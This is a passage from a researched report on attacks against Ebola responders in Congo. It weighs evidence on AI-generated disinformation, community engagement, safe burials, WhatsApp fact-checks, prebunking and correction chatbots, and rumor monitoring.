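The effect would be larger if people repeated a falsehood more quickly. If a generated clip cut the doubling time from 30 minutes to 20, a rumor that started with ten people would reach 40,960 in four hours in a large enough city, 16 times as many as at the slower rate. No study has measured whether generated clips speed up rumors about responders.

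### From belief to a crowd

Research on Rwandan radio and German Facebook posts gives good reason to think that messages can increase violence where people are already hostile. It does not show that AI-made messages have increased violence against aid or health workers. Attempts to classify AI content by its potential harm show that there are many steps at which a falsehood can fail to cause harm.

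*AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) set aside 17 AI-generated claims because they were only narrowly inaccurate and had little potential to mislead anyone about anything substantive. It set aside another 19 because acting on them would have changed little. One was a generated image of a sports car that had supposedly survived the January 2025 fires around Los Angeles. It set aside a further 24 because too few people believed them for the consequence in question to follow.

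Rumors about responders would more often count as dangerous under such a test. Someone who acts on the claim that a burial team steals organs may kill a volunteer. A small number of believers is also less reassuring, because a few people are enough for an attack.

History may explain the anger better than any message. In an essay that allAfrica's *Ebola Outbreak* (2026) republished, Sriram Shamasunder criticizes international agencies for responding to the burning of the treatment tent in Mongbwalu with more education and correction of misinformation. He thinks the agencies assumed people did not understand Ebola. He points instead to a history in which colonial governments kept people healthy in order to extract resources.

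Africa CDC takes a middle position in its *Statement on attacks against health facilities during the Bundibugyo virus disease response*, in which its director general, Jean Kaseya, names fear, misinformation, mistrust and lack of engagement as barriers to controlling outbreaks. At a workshop for journalists in Nairobi in October, as Kenya confirmed its second Ebola case, WHO and Africa CDC officials called for joint action against misinformation. Xinhua's report, *WHO, Africa CDC urge coordinated action against misinformation undermining Ebola response* (2026), does not mention AI.

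Warnings can also be recorded as evidence of harm. The OECD runs a monitor that collects news reports of harm from AI. Its entry on UNHCR's July statement, *AI-Driven Misinformation Causes Harm to Refugees and Aid Workers*, is labeled "AI incident", with a software-written explanation that the use of AI "has directly led to harm". UNHCR had reported deepfakes of its representative in Libya alongside protests and threats, but had not shown that the deepfakes caused them. The OECD notes that the monitor's contents are not its official views, but a researcher counting entries would still count this one as a case.

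### Whether defenders gain less

A community member in China told IFRC that the cost of refuting rumors is "completely mismatched" with the cost of spreading them. This gap existed before generative AI, so the question is whether the technology has widened it.

Generative AI seems to help people who spread rumors and people who counter them about equally with writing and translating. A health ministry can produce a radio script as easily as a liar can produce an accusation. Chatbots can talk people out of conspiracy theories as well as into them, and Simon, Altay and Mercier note that journalists can use AI to improve reliable news.

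Most of the defenders' work, though, is checking facts and getting statements approved. Someone who invents a story about poisoned children can publish it at once, while someone who wants to refute it has to find the children, ask the doctors what happened and persuade an official to approve a statement. Software that writes the denial in seconds saves little time if the approval takes days. At an IFRC workshop in July 2025, participants warned that organizations often check a message for so long that harmful content fills the gap.

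Corrections may also reach fewer people than the rumors do. Schroeder and colleagues warn that an online fact-check may not reach people offline who have heard the falsehood. A mother may hear at the market that the vaccine is poison and never meet anyone who has read the correction. Online lies and corrections both reach people offline only when someone passes them on, and people are probably more likely to repeat a frightening accusation than a correction.

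People who counter rumors could even lose trust by using AI themselves. Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, notes that the public in many countries already dislikes governments and the news media using AI. Simon considers careless use by institutions a bigger danger to democracy than persuasive chatbots. In a town that suspects officials of faking an epidemic, a government message in a synthetic voice could add to the suspicion.

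These are reasons to expect a widening gap, but no study has measured what both sides gained from AI in the same outbreak.

### The same panic with and without AI

Imagine that in a town where nobody has used generative AI, six schoolchildren faint on a hot morning, an hour after a vaccination team has left. A parent films them, and the clip circulates with a message that the vaccine is poison. By afternoon a crowd has gathered at the clinic and beaten a vaccinator.

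In another version of this scenario, the town and the morning are the same, but at noon a voice note arrives in which the district doctor seems to admit that the vaccine had expired. The voice is an AI clone of the doctor's. By afternoon, a crowd gathers and beats a vaccinator.

An investigator who reaches the second town will find a fake followed by an attack, and may well conclude that the fake caused the attack. The comparison with the first town shows why this conclusion is unsafe. But a real investigator sees only one version of events, and so needs evidence that would differ depending on whether the fake caused the attack.

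The best sign that a fake shaped an attack would be a crowd acting on details found only in the fake. Suppose the doctor's cloned voice names a nurse who supposedly knew about the expired vaccine, and the crowd goes to her house. The children's fainting cannot explain that choice, so the voice note must have shaped the attack, even if some attack would have happened without it.

Interviews could help if investigators also spoke to people who stayed at home. If everybody in town heard the voice note, it cannot explain why 40 people went to the clinic and 2,000 did not. If most of the 40 had heard it and few of the others had, the note is a plausible cause, although angrier people may be more likely to belong to the WhatsApp groups where such notes circulate.

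Comparing many towns would be more convincing. Researchers could look for towns where the mobile network happened to fail that morning, as the German and Indian studies did with internet outages. But they would need to know where the voice note went, which WhatsApp's encryption makes very difficult.

Comparing the number of attacks before and after generative AI became common would not settle whether it raises the risk. WHO verified 81 attacks on health care in Congo during about six months of the current epidemic. If AI increased the danger by a fifth, the expected number would rise to about 97. But two six-month periods with the same danger could easily differ by 13 or more attacks by chance, and by more if one attack tends to set off others. Changes in the fighting and the size of the epidemic would also affect the counts. AI could therefore be causing a substantial number of attacks without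 visibly changing the totals.

### Which premises stand

Generative AI has made convincing falsehoods much easier to produce, as the argument requires. The argument also requires that difficulty used to hold liars back. That is true of impersonating a trusted person, but not of the accusations in the best-documented attacks, which people spread by word of mouth or with simple recordings.

Evidence from Rwanda indicates that messages can make a crowd violent, but no one has tested whether an AI-made message has ever turned a crowd on responders. It is also untested whether people in the places where responders are at risk believe generated falsehoods more than ordinary ones. The skeptics' evidence comes from other places, and those who warn of the danger have not measured it either. Defenders plausibly gain less from generative AI than attackers do, mainly because they have to find out what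 happened before they can answer, but this is untested too.

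## Community engagement: listening, and changing the response

Responders can answer a rumor sooner if they already know what people are saying. They can also change whatever in their own work makes the rumor believable. Aid organizations call this community engagement, which means listening to the affected population, answering them, sharing decisions with them and changing how the response is run.

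In the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–16, many organizations were slow to deal with rumors. For *Qualitative Review of Organizational Responses to Rumors*, Brandt, Katalenich and Seal (2021) interviewed 34 people who had worked on the epidemic in Liberia or Sierra Leone. Only 13 described a formal system for identifying rumors, and several did not know that a national one existed. An international worker in Liberia remembered a lot of "laughing [rumors] off" at the ministry in the early months. During the same epidemic, IFRC moved from fighting misinformation to treating rumors as a source of information, according to the conference report *Biological Risks to Public Health*.

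### From a doorstep to a decision

The Red Cross applied this idea on a large scale in eastern Congo during the 2018–20 epidemic. With the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), it built a community feedback system, which is a routine for recording what people say and ask, analyzing it and passing it to those who can act on it. *New Mixed Methods Approach for Monitoring Community Perceptions of Ebola* (Earle-Richardson, Erlach and colleagues, 2021) describes how it worked.

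More than 800 volunteers took part across 29 health zones. They worked in pairs, and each pair visited 15 homes. One volunteer talked about Ebola and answered questions while the other wrote down any belief, complaint, question or suggestion that came up. The volunteers explained why they were taking notes. They had no questionnaire, so people raised whatever was on their minds.

Supervisors collected the forms, and data managers typed the comments into a spreadsheet. Coders then chose a label for each comment from a menu, such as "Ebola does not exist" or "mistrust of Ebola treatment center", so that analysts could count thousands of remarks people made in their own words. CDC produced more than 80 reports, each on 1,000 to 3,000 comments, and sent them to the Red Cross within about two weeks of the visits, according to Earle-Richardson, Nestor and Prue (2025), in *Progressive Development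 of a New Tool for Rapid Thematic Analysis*.

IFRC presented the results to the local commissions that managed the response, and the commissions could then change it. Volunteers carried a sheet of answers to common questions, and response leaders replied to the community's comments in their printed and radio updates.

Between August 2018 and February 2020, volunteers recorded 292,232 comments in areas with recent Ebola cases. About a third were statements, the category that included rumors, and most of the rest were questions and suggestions. People asked for handwashing stations 15,218 times, more than twice as often as they said that Ebola did not exist. The comments do not show how common each view was, because volunteers did not sample households and recorded nothing from people who refused to open the door.

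### Stones in the body bag

In Beni, volunteers heard rumors that burial teams were putting stones in the body bags instead of the dead, and that responders were selling organs. IFRC responded by buying transparent body bags, its adviser Ombretta Baggio said in Devex's *Community engagement in Ebola-hit DRC*.

In Beni, comments about stolen organs and bodies declined over time and did not rise when cases did. Earle-Richardson and colleagues think the new bags helped. But they looked for such patterns afterward, and responders were changing several other things in the same months, so the bags may explain only part of the decline.

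Responders in West Africa had already faced this rumor. Brandt and colleagues report that burial teams there changed their bags to show the face after people said the bags held rocks. In June 2026, a crowd in Bunia that had heard the coffin was empty attacked a burial team. A transparent bag does not help once the coffin is closed, so someone the neighbors trust has to see the body first.

Complaints contributed to other changes. Response leaders hired more local health staff, brought in Ebola survivors and traditional healers, and sent out fewer vehicles. In June 2019 they made more people eligible for the vaccine, and vaccinations in Beni rose sharply that summer.

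Comments about distrust of treatment centers did not clearly decline. In Katwa and Butembo they became more frequent in April and May 2019, around the same time as a wave of attacks on responders. An increase like that might one day serve as a warning, but Earle-Richardson and colleagues do not show that it came before the attacks. They also work for the organizations that built the system they were evaluating.

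### What the studies measured

None of the main studies of engagement counted attacks on responders as an outcome. Researchers mostly measured whether people reported illness, trusted officials or followed the rules.

The strongest evidence comes from an experiment that originally had nothing to do with Ebola. Christensen, Dube and colleagues (*Building Resilient Health Systems*, 2020) worked with Sierra Leone's government and three aid organizations to randomly assign 254 government clinics to three groups. In the first group, patients received scorecards rating the service, met the staff to discuss them and agreed on a plan for improvement, with follow-up meetings after one, three and nine months. In the second, staff competed for a letter of commendation and a plaque or wall clock. The third group carried on as before.

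The trial ended in June 2013, and Ebola reached Sierra Leone the following May. Christensen and colleagues then compared 160 small areas, each with one clinic from the trial. Areas with either program reported 62 percent more suspected Ebola cases than areas with neither. The researchers estimate that this reduced the number of people each patient infected by about 19 percent.

Roughly one patient died for every seven who reported in areas with a program, compared with one for every four elsewhere. The proportion of reported patients who had Ebola was about the same in both kinds of area, so the lower death rate doesn't seem to be due only to more people without Ebola coming forward.

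The awards raised reporting without any public meetings, and the difference between the two programs was too small to distinguish from chance. People may have trusted these clinics mainly because the staff treated them better, whether or not anyone had asked for their views. The meetings still had an advantage, since survival improved mainly where they took place.

Similar programs have had mixed results. One in Uganda in 2004–05 cut child deaths by a third, but a later one there had weak effects, perhaps because far fewer children were dying by then. An Ebola team cannot copy the Sierra Leone program in the middle of an epidemic, because the program's benefits came from clinics that people had been using for years.

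Liberia's government tried engagement during the Ebola epidemic, when many people thought the disease was a scheme to attract aid money. In mid-2014 it sent health ministry staff door to door in the capital, Monrovia. It soon stopped because they met disbelief and "outright violence", according to Tsai, Morse and Blair (2020), in *Building Credibility and Cooperation in Low-Trust Settings*. The government then recruited volunteers to visit homes in their own neighborhoods and gave them one or two days of training and an official badge or T-shirt.

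Tsai and colleagues surveyed a representative sample of Monrovia's adults that December. They compared the roughly 40 percent who reported a visit with others in the same community.

| What people said | Difference among those visited, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Supported burial by government workers | 26 higher |
| Supported cremation of people who died with Ebola-like symptoms | 11 higher |
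| Supported the curfew | 10 higher |
| Trusted the health ministry | 9 higher |
| Thought the health ministry was corrupt | 8 lower |
| Had attended a banned gathering in the past two weeks | 10 lower |

The government did not choose households at random, so volunteers might have visited people who already trusted it more. To check this, the researchers interviewed 610 people again in March 2015. Those who had trusted the government more in December were no more likely to have been visited since. This reduces the concern, but people were describing their own behavior and may have made it sound better than it was.

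Visits by aid organizations were associated with better knowledge of Ebola but not clearly with more trust or compliance, so accurate information alone may not have been enough. Tsai and colleagues think people believed the volunteers because they could hold the volunteers accountable. Neighbors could see that the volunteers were not getting rich from Ebola, and knew where to find them if they lied. Some volunteers gave out their contact details, according to MIT News' *How door-to-door canvassing slowed an epidemic*.

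The study's evidence on violence comes from testimony. A city social worker said that the volunteers, too, had a hard time at first, but "gradually they succeeded". Nobody counted how often residents attacked either group.

Annie Wilkinson and James Fairhead studied resistance itself in a 2017 comparison of Guinea and Sierra Leone. The two countries have broadly similar cultures, but violent resistance to Ebola teams was common in Guinea and rarer in Sierra Leone. Wilkinson and Fairhead attribute this to people's experience of the state and to how well each country's response worked with institutions people already trusted. A comparison of two countries cannot rule out other explanations, but theirs fits the killings in Womey, where villagers attacked a delegation that had come to talk.

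Reviews of research on other epidemics have reached similar conclusions. Earle-Richardson, Nestor and Prue cite a review of Covid-19 policy advice that found strong support for using trusted leaders to persuade people to follow health measures. This review also looked at compliance rather than violence.

### Safer burials

Burial reform has a medical purpose as well as a social one. *Estimating the number of secondary Ebola cases resulting from an unsafe burial* draws on interviews with relatives and neighbors in six districts of Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. It estimates that each unsafe burial led to 2.58 further cases on average, and that the Red Cross's burials prevented between 1,411 and 10,452 cases. The range is wide because prevented infections cannot be observed. People who had cared for the patient before death were at least two and a half times as likely to catch Ebola as those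 who only touched the body afterward, so the most dangerous contact may be over before a burial team arrives.

Teams often could not complete a burial as planned. In eastern Congo in 2018–19, the Red Cross and its partners received 14,624 requests for safe burials and responded to 99 percent of them, mostly within a day. But only 61 percent of the burials included every required step, short of the 80 percent target, according to *Performance of a safe and dignified burial intervention during an Ebola epidemic*. Failures were more common during a period of high insecurity and where the family or community objected. Failures can lead to more failures, because an unsafe burial may infect more people, and each new death brings another burial team to a suspicious neighborhood.

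Some objections do not come from false beliefs. In September 2026 a family in Mutumbi, near Bunia, delayed a burial for more than 24 hours because their rites required mourners to lie on the body. They said that using a body bag would be like condemning the dead person's soul, according to the WHO Regional Office for Africa's *Reconciling Ebola response and community needs to prevent transmission* (2026). Showing the family the dead person's face would not address such an objection. A team can offer other ways to say goodbye, but it cannot make lying on the body safe.

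### Engagement in the 2026 epidemic

*Fighting fear* (Kahondwa, 2026) describes health workers and religious leaders in Ituri going door to door to answer rumors and persuade sick people to seek treatment early. Community health workers elsewhere in the response do similar work and help neighbors report suspected cases, according to *To Stop Ebola, Trust Must Move as Fast as Information* (2026), by VillageReach, a charity that supports community health care.

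Yap Boum, who coordinates Africa CDC's Ebola work in Congo, told Deutsche Welle that by August the response's chain of command left out village chiefs (allAfrica, *Ebola*, 2026). Community volunteers answered to the local head nurse, who answered to the health zone's chief doctor. But a chief knows at once when five people in the village have died, so Africa CDC moved to a system in which each chief names a representative to work with the teams.

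Boum gave the example of washing bodies. In some communities, people believe that the dead are clean before God only if someone has washed them, so families do this before they call the burial team. The chief's representative can explain this custom to the team in advance and tell them what else the village needs.

At PK51, then the center of the epidemic, residents told Boum's team what else they needed. The authorities had closed private health facilities because of Ebola, so pregnant women had nowhere to give birth and people with malaria had nowhere to get treatment. Residents had also heard about large sums for the response and wanted to know what they would get from it. Proving that Ebola exists would not calm a crowd that resents an ambulance for these reasons.

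Engagement has not stopped the attacks, partly because the village-based approach was still new three months into the epidemic and the epidemic was outgrowing the response. In August the UN's Ebola coordinator said the disease was spreading across an area larger than France, and Africa CDC thought officials were detecting only 30 to 40 percent of cases, Health Policy Watch reported. By December 2, cases had occurred in 249 health areas. A village that no volunteer has visited may first learn about the response when a burial team arrives.

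Money and equipment are short too. Many health workers have not received their full pay. WHO lists poor mobile coverage and too little transport for supervisors among the obstacles, and a volunteer who cannot reach a supervisor cannot pass on a new rumor. In Libya, where false information spread during the 2023 floods, the IFRC report warns that shrinking funds for local journalism give more room to people who spread falsehoods for money or political gain.

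Fighting limits what community engagement can achieve. allAfrica's *Faith, Fear and Trust* (2026) reports that people in one village threatened to call armed rebels if a burial team stayed, and forced it to leave. A chief's representative may win over the neighbors but has little influence over the rebels.

Without a vaccine, leaders in 2026 also cannot respond to complaints about unfair access by vaccinating more people, as they could in 2019. There is no approved treatment either, so a family has less to gain from sending a relative to a treatment center.

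*Angry Mobs Are Attacking Health Workers in Congo* (Schneid, 2026) reports that a crowd stormed Nyakunde's hospital in Ituri in July. VillageReach describes awareness sessions in the same area. Such attacks do not prove that engagement has failed, because without similar places that had no volunteers for comparison, nobody can tell whether engagement made other attacks less likely.

### When listening changes nothing

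Some of what agencies call engagement is one-way messaging. Boum described sending communicators into communities in caravans as the classic method. Juliet Bedford, an anthropologist who advised the earlier Congo response, told Devex that often only communication staff used findings about what communities thought. If the people who run burials and treatment centers never see a complaint, the volunteer who recorded it can only explain the same practice better.

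Teams can also break the promises they make to communities, which gives families good reason to disbelieve the next one. In a UNICEF survey in Katwa and Kalunguta in December 2018, people reported that burial teams had buried the dead in dirty clothes, or without facing the head toward the village or mountain as custom required. UNICEF's Grant Leaity told Devex that teams had sometimes told communities one thing about burials and done another.

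People can accept a vaccine under pressure without being persuaded. In Kallay, Muhoza and colleagues' *Perceptions of factors influencing Ebola vaccine acceptance* (2026), health workers in North Kivu said they had taken the vaccine during the 2018–20 epidemic because they might otherwise lose their jobs. A religious leader in Beni said people had forced him to accept it "with threats against me and my whole family". A count of vaccinations would include him as a success for the campaign, although he may have trusted it less afterwards.

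One-way messages can do harm even when they are accurate. Responders told Brandt and colleagues that early messages in West Africa stressed how likely Ebola was to kill. Families concluded that a treatment center had little to offer, and hid the sick. A conversation might have exposed the problem, because families could have asked why they should send a relative away to die. The responders generally considered interactive radio programs the most effective use of mass media.

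A deeper objection is that engagement treats distrust as a problem in the community when the response itself may be the cause. SSHAP, a group of social scientists that advises humanitarian agencies, describes people in North Kivu and Ituri as having a "rational distrust born of decades of violence and displacement". Tsai and colleagues accept that it is not always good for governments to persuade their citizens. Friendly volunteers could make people trust an operation whose managers are stealing from it.

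Listening can expose such problems, which helps if managers act on what they hear. Responders told Brandt and colleagues that some rumors in West Africa were partly true, including those about profiteering and favoritism in hiring, and that it was best to admit this. In Congo, "Ebola is a business" was among the most common complaints, with 12,771 comments. Hiring local staff and using fewer vehicles addressed part of that complaint. An audit, with punishment for people who took kickbacks, would have addressed more.

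### Who bears the danger

According to Tsai and colleagues' Liberian study, volunteers were believable partly because their neighbors could punish them if they lied. Living among people who can punish them also puts volunteers in danger when those neighbors turn on them over a false accusation, as happened to the nurse in Bafwasende. Like UNHCR's Libyan employees, the volunteers cannot easily leave.

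The Red Cross trained its team leaders in Congo to consult neighborhood leaders before visiting homes, and to stop work for the day at early signs of tension. These precautions protect volunteers during visits, but not after they go home. Agencies that rely on local people's credibility could at least pay them on time and help them move if neighbors threaten them.

Armed escorts are the usual alternative, but they can make people suspicious. One person in Congo asked Red Cross volunteers, "Why are the hospitals being guarded by armed men?" Where soldiers have robbed or killed civilians, people may see a team that arrives with them as part of the same force. According to Devex, social scientists advised responders in 2019 to avoid long convoys and to keep police and soldiers away from burials, but some organizations replied that the area was too dangerous.

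That reply is reasonable where armed groups are targeting responders. A better conversation with villagers would not have stopped the militiamen who killed Richard Mouzoko in Butembo. But escorts may attract gunmen who want to kill police, as in Pakistan. It is unclear how many of them would have shot the vaccinators if the police had not been there.

Comparing visits with and without escorts could mislead, because agencies send escorts to the most dangerous places. Suppose crowds attack 10 of every 100 escorted visits and 2 of every 100 others. Escorts would seem to make attacks five times as likely. But if crowds would have attacked 20 of every 100 escorted visits had there been no escorts, the escorts halved the number of attacks.

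No published comparison from the Congolese epidemics settles whether teams should use guards, so the choice depends on the likely attacker. Guards make more sense on a road where armed groups ambush vehicles than at a funeral where a family is angry about a body. Teams can keep guards out of sight nearby, though a crowd that discovers them may take them as proof of deceit.

### When the rumor comes with AI-made evidence

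All these studies of engagement use data from before convincing generated videos and cloned voices were widely available. Nobody has tested how well engagement works against them, but the way it works gives some clues.

Volunteers may be well placed to discover fakes that spread in private WhatsApp messages, which outsiders cannot see. For example, a woman who has heard a cloned voice note might tell them that the district doctor has admitted poisoning children. The Red Cross form had sections for statements, questions and suggestions but none for where a person had heard the claim, so analysts could have mistaken a report like hers for an ordinary rumor. Volunteers would need to ask about the source and ideally get a copy that someone could play to the doctor.

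A report that takes two weeks is too slow when a rumor can lead to killings within days, as in Tshopo. Later versions of CDC's spreadsheet let coders mark a comment for immediate attention, but someone still has to type in the comment. In Liberia, health volunteers sent rumors by text message with the location attached, so staff could alert colleagues in that village. With a similar system, the doctor could learn of a fake the same day, if the village has a phone signal.

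Answering a rumor might work better in person than on a screen. IFRC reports that many people, especially the young, trust bystander footage more than traditional news, and a generated clip that looks like phone footage can exploit that trust. But a doctor who comes to the village square and answers questions cannot easily be dismissed as AI. The visit would be dangerous if a crowd had already gathered, and it would not convince someone who believed that the doctor had confessed and was now lying.

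Face-to-face checking is less useful when the fake shows someone far away. If a clip shows a minister in Kinshasa announcing that Ebola was invented, nobody in the village can go and ask the minister. The volunteer can only pass on an official denial, which people who distrust the government have little reason to accept. A volunteer who admits to not yet knowing whether the clip is real may keep more credibility than one who wrongly calls it fake without checking.

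The greater danger may be a faked message from the volunteer. Someone could clone the voice of a chief's representative and announce that a team is coming to take away the sick, and neighbors might act before anyone checked with the representative in person. Villages could agree in advance that the chief or the representative will announce such visits only in person, at a known place. People would then have reason to doubt a voice note, even one that sounded exactly right.

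## Corrections, platform rules, law and AI tools for responders

Villagers can check a suspicious voice note by walking to the chief's house, but most residents of a city like Kisangani have no chief to ask, and a false story there can cross several neighborhoods before any volunteer hears of it. Fact-checkers, platforms and governments can respond in other ways, but they had little time in the documented cases. In Tshopo, about three days passed between the first church video and the killings. In Peshawar, parents filled the hospitals within hours.

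### Fact-checks sent by WhatsApp

The best evidence that a correction can change behavior within days comes from Zimbabwe. For *Countering misinformation via WhatsApp*, Bowles, Larreguy and Liu (2020) worked with Kubatana, a civil society group that sends news to about 27,000 WhatsApp subscribers. In each of two weeks during a Covid-19 lockdown, Kubatana sent a short message to about half of its mailing lists on Monday and to the rest on Saturday. One message explained social distancing, and the other debunked fake cures. A Thursday survey therefore reached some people who had received the message and some who had not.

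People who had received the message got about 7 percentage points more of the factual questions right. The researchers also estimated how many people had broken the lockdown, which respondents might not admit. They gave some respondents a list of four harmless activities and others the same list plus a visit to friends or family, and asked only how many they had done. If the first group averages 2 and the second 2.37, about 37 percent of people made a visit. By this method, 37 percent of those still waiting for the message had broken the lockdown, compared with 7 percent of those who had received it.

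That drop is probably overstated. Only 1 to 2 percent of subscribers answered the survey, and a list experiment is imprecise with fewer than 900 people. Bowles and colleagues also point out that the subscribers had chosen to hear from a human rights group. People who think vaccinators are poisoners are unlikely to subscribe to one.

In a longer trial in South Africa, the fact-checking organization Africa Check sent people three fact-checks over WhatsApp every two weeks for six months, either as one-sentence texts or as podcasts of four to eight minutes. Some participants could earn money by answering quizzes about the fact-checks. By the end, this group was slightly better at telling true stories from false ones that Africa Check had not covered. The gain was 0.06 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. People who were not offered money paid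 much less attention to the fact-checks and showed little improvement.

The one-sentence texts worked at least as well as the podcasts. Only the podcast whose presenters sympathized with worried listeners improved judgment as much as the texts did. A short text is also the quickest correction to write and the cheapest to download.

*Debunking highly prevalent health misinformation using audio dramas delivered by WhatsApp* (Winters, Oppenheim and colleagues, 2021) tested two ways of correcting a rumor with 736 adults in Freetown, Sierra Leone, about half of whom believed that mosquitoes cause typhoid. Some received episodes of a drama in Krio, the local common language, that stated the false belief and explained why it was wrong. Others received episodes that gave only the correct information. Both versions reduced the false belief, and the one that stated it seemed to work better, although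 fact-checkers have long worried that repeating a rumor to deny it will spread it further.

This suggests a radio announcer in Ituri can say what the rumor is. But nobody in Freetown was accusing a neighbor of spreading typhoid, and participants had about two months to listen and think.

### Warnings given in advance

Some rumors spread slowly enough to leave time to warn the next town. By January 2026 the Tshopo rumor had reached Kindu, the capital of Maniema province, where the Africa Infodemic Response Alliance reports serious assaults and at least one death. It then appeared in Tanganyika and, by March, in Lualaba, where some people avoided handshakes and waved elastic bands and pins as protection. Officials in Lualaba had five months to explain on the radio what had happened in Tshopo.

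Prebunking, which psychologists also call inoculation, shows people a weakened version of a false claim and explains the trick behind it before they meet the real thing. In a trial with more than 2,000 young South African women, researchers showed some of them short videos that debunked claims about a future HIV vaccine. Young women helped write the scripts and told the researchers that the first drafts needed to be "deHarvardised". Participants who watched the videos became more willing to take such a vaccine, even after seeing misinformation about it, the researchers wrote in the magazine Leadership.

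A warning may protect people only against the claim it describes. *I Don't Believe Misinformation, But I Might Share It* (Ancina, Zumbrägel and Krämer, 2026) reports an online experiment with 154 people on false claims in messaging apps. Only a warning that matched the argument in the false message made the message less believable, and even that warning did not make people less likely to share it.

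Health workers can predict some rumors, such as the sterilization story before a polio campaign or the stolen-organs story before an Ebola burial. Preparing a warning takes weeks, but it is then in place before the rumor arrives. The warning could frighten people who would never have heard the rumor.

### Chatbots that correct false beliefs

Chatbots can talk people out of false beliefs as well as into them. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which responded to the reasons each person gave. Their belief fell by about 20 percent, and the effect lasted at least two months.

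Many of those theories were decades old, so the chatbot had plenty of evidence to cite. There is much less evidence about a new rumor. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, therefore ran one experiment starting three days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and another starting six days after the assassination of the US political activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. On a 100-point scale, belief fell about 7 points more among participants who discussed their own theory with the AI than among those who talked with it about something else, and about 6 points more than among those who read a list of the known facts.

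Almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump. In conversations about the shooting, the AI cited fewer facts than in conversations about old theories, and more often advised patience or asked what evidence would change the person's mind. That is encouraging for responders, who often have no facts on the first day. But the conversations did not increase trust in the official account of the shooting, possibly because there hardly was one.

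The Kirk experiment was the only correction trial described here that also measured support for political violence. Support averaged about 12 points out of 100 both among people who discussed their theory with the AI and among those who discussed something else. Costello and colleagues suggest that it was already too low to fall much. So the experiment cannot show how a chatbot would affect people in a town where many think an attack is justified.

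Trials of chatbots that discuss vaccines have given mixed results, partly because they compared the chatbots with different alternatives. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, studied 1,297 parents in Britain, Canada and the United States. Three minutes with a chatbot made parents more willing to vaccinate their children, but official leaflets worked at least as well. After 45 days the chatbot's effect had disappeared, while the leaflets still had a modest effect. Neither increased the number of parents who said their child had been vaccinated.

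The results were better in China, where Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied 2,671 parents of schoolgirls in *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*. After two weeks, 7.1 percent of those with access to a chatbot had booked or received an HPV vaccination for their daughter, compared with 1.8 percent of the others. Most of these were bookings. Parents with the chatbot also became slightly better at recognizing rumors, scoring 2.7 out of 4 instead of 2.5. The comparison group received only the usual local promotion, so a good leaflet might have done as well. About half of the parents with the chatbot also consulted a health professional about the vaccine, against 18 percent of the others, so the chatbot may have worked partly by sending people to someone they trusted.

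There is little evidence from Africa. allAfrica's *AI Chatbots Can Boost Public Health in Africa* describes a review that found only one health chatbot in operation with a measurable effect. It ran on Facebook Messenger in Kenya and Nigeria, in English only, and more than 22,000 people used it. One of its designers writes in Center for Global Development's *The US Just Changed Vaccine Guidance. Can AI Help Families Decide?* that it made people more willing to get a Covid-19 vaccine, especially the most hesitant. The team did not measure how many then got vaccinated. The chatbot used prepared answers rather than generating its own, which limits what it can say but prevents it from making up a vaccine.

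Relying on a chatbot may also leave people less able to judge for themselves. In *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*, Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026) showed about 2,200 people in India, Singapore and the United States genuine photographs with false captions. Participants then discussed the claims with a fact-checking chatbot, read an explanation, received only links, or received no correction. The chatbot users were at first slightly better at telling true from false. A week later, without the chatbot, their ability to do so had declined relative to that of people who had received no correction. Jaidka and colleagues suspect that users had learned to trust the chatbot's verdict rather than check claims themselves.

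All three kinds of correction reduced people's willingness to share false claims by similar amounts. A few links may therefore slow a rumor about as much as a chatbot would, at far lower cost.

A chatbot also helps only people who open it, and a man walking to a clinic with his neighbors is unlikely to stop and do so. It may be more useful to give the chatbot to the volunteer who talks to him. The volunteer can put its answers into the local language and leave out anything that sounds wrong. Community health workers in Kenya gave high ratings to training videos and a WhatsApp chatbot for answering questions about vaccines, but the ratings don't show that the parents they visited were convinced.

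People need to check AI-written health messages before using them. Gavi's *Vaccines and motherhood* describes a comparison of 120 health messages from Kenya and Nigeria, 40 of them generated by AI. The AI messages were more creative but contained more errors. One tried to reassure young Kenyans about fertility with the slogan "YOUNG, LIT, AND VAXXED!"

### What monitors hear, and what they miss

The Africa Infodemic Response Alliance searches news articles and public social media posts for health rumors. Its analysts filter the results and sort the problems they find by disease and by type, such as misinformation or a lack of information. They then recommend what health agencies should say.

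The Africa Infodemic Response Alliance counted 13,745 social media items about mpox, HIV and hepatitis B from January and February 2026. X accounted for 76 percent and Facebook for 22 percent, while only 36 items came from TikTok. The same report mentions more than 400 TikTok videos about the atrophy rumor in and around one city in Lualaba. The topics differ, but the low count suggests that the search misses most of TikTok. One likely reason is that search tools match written words, and people in videos mostly speak.

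The count excludes WhatsApp because outsiders cannot read private chats. It also misses stories told in taxis or sermons unless somebody films them or writes about them, which may happen only after an attack. In Tshopo, the Africa Infodemic Response Alliance's warning came from a colleague in the province. The alliance also learned of WhatsApp voice notes in Butembo with false claims about yellow fever vaccines, probably from people who had received them, and reported this in its *AIRA Infodemic Insights Report* (2025).

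Software could help sort messages that members of a chat group choose to hand over. *WhatsApp Vaccine Discourse (WhaVax)* (2026) compares several kinds of AI on real WhatsApp messages about vaccines, which experts had labeled as misinformation or not.

A telephone line can pick up some spoken rumors. A health line that WHO manages took 31,636 calls in the last three months of 2025, compared with 3,331 in the first three, according to Reuters. The increase could reflect better publicity as well as more rumors. People who are already certain of what they believe are probably less likely to call.

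After cuts in foreign aid, the alliance has staff in three countries instead of five, and its AI monitoring platform is out of use for lack of money. Its *Insights Report* is meant to appear every two weeks, but coverage skipped from the second half of October 2025 (issue 173) to January 2026 (issue 174), leaving out the two months before the Tshopo rumor resurfaced in Kindu. The alliance does not explain the gap, though lack of money is a likely reason.

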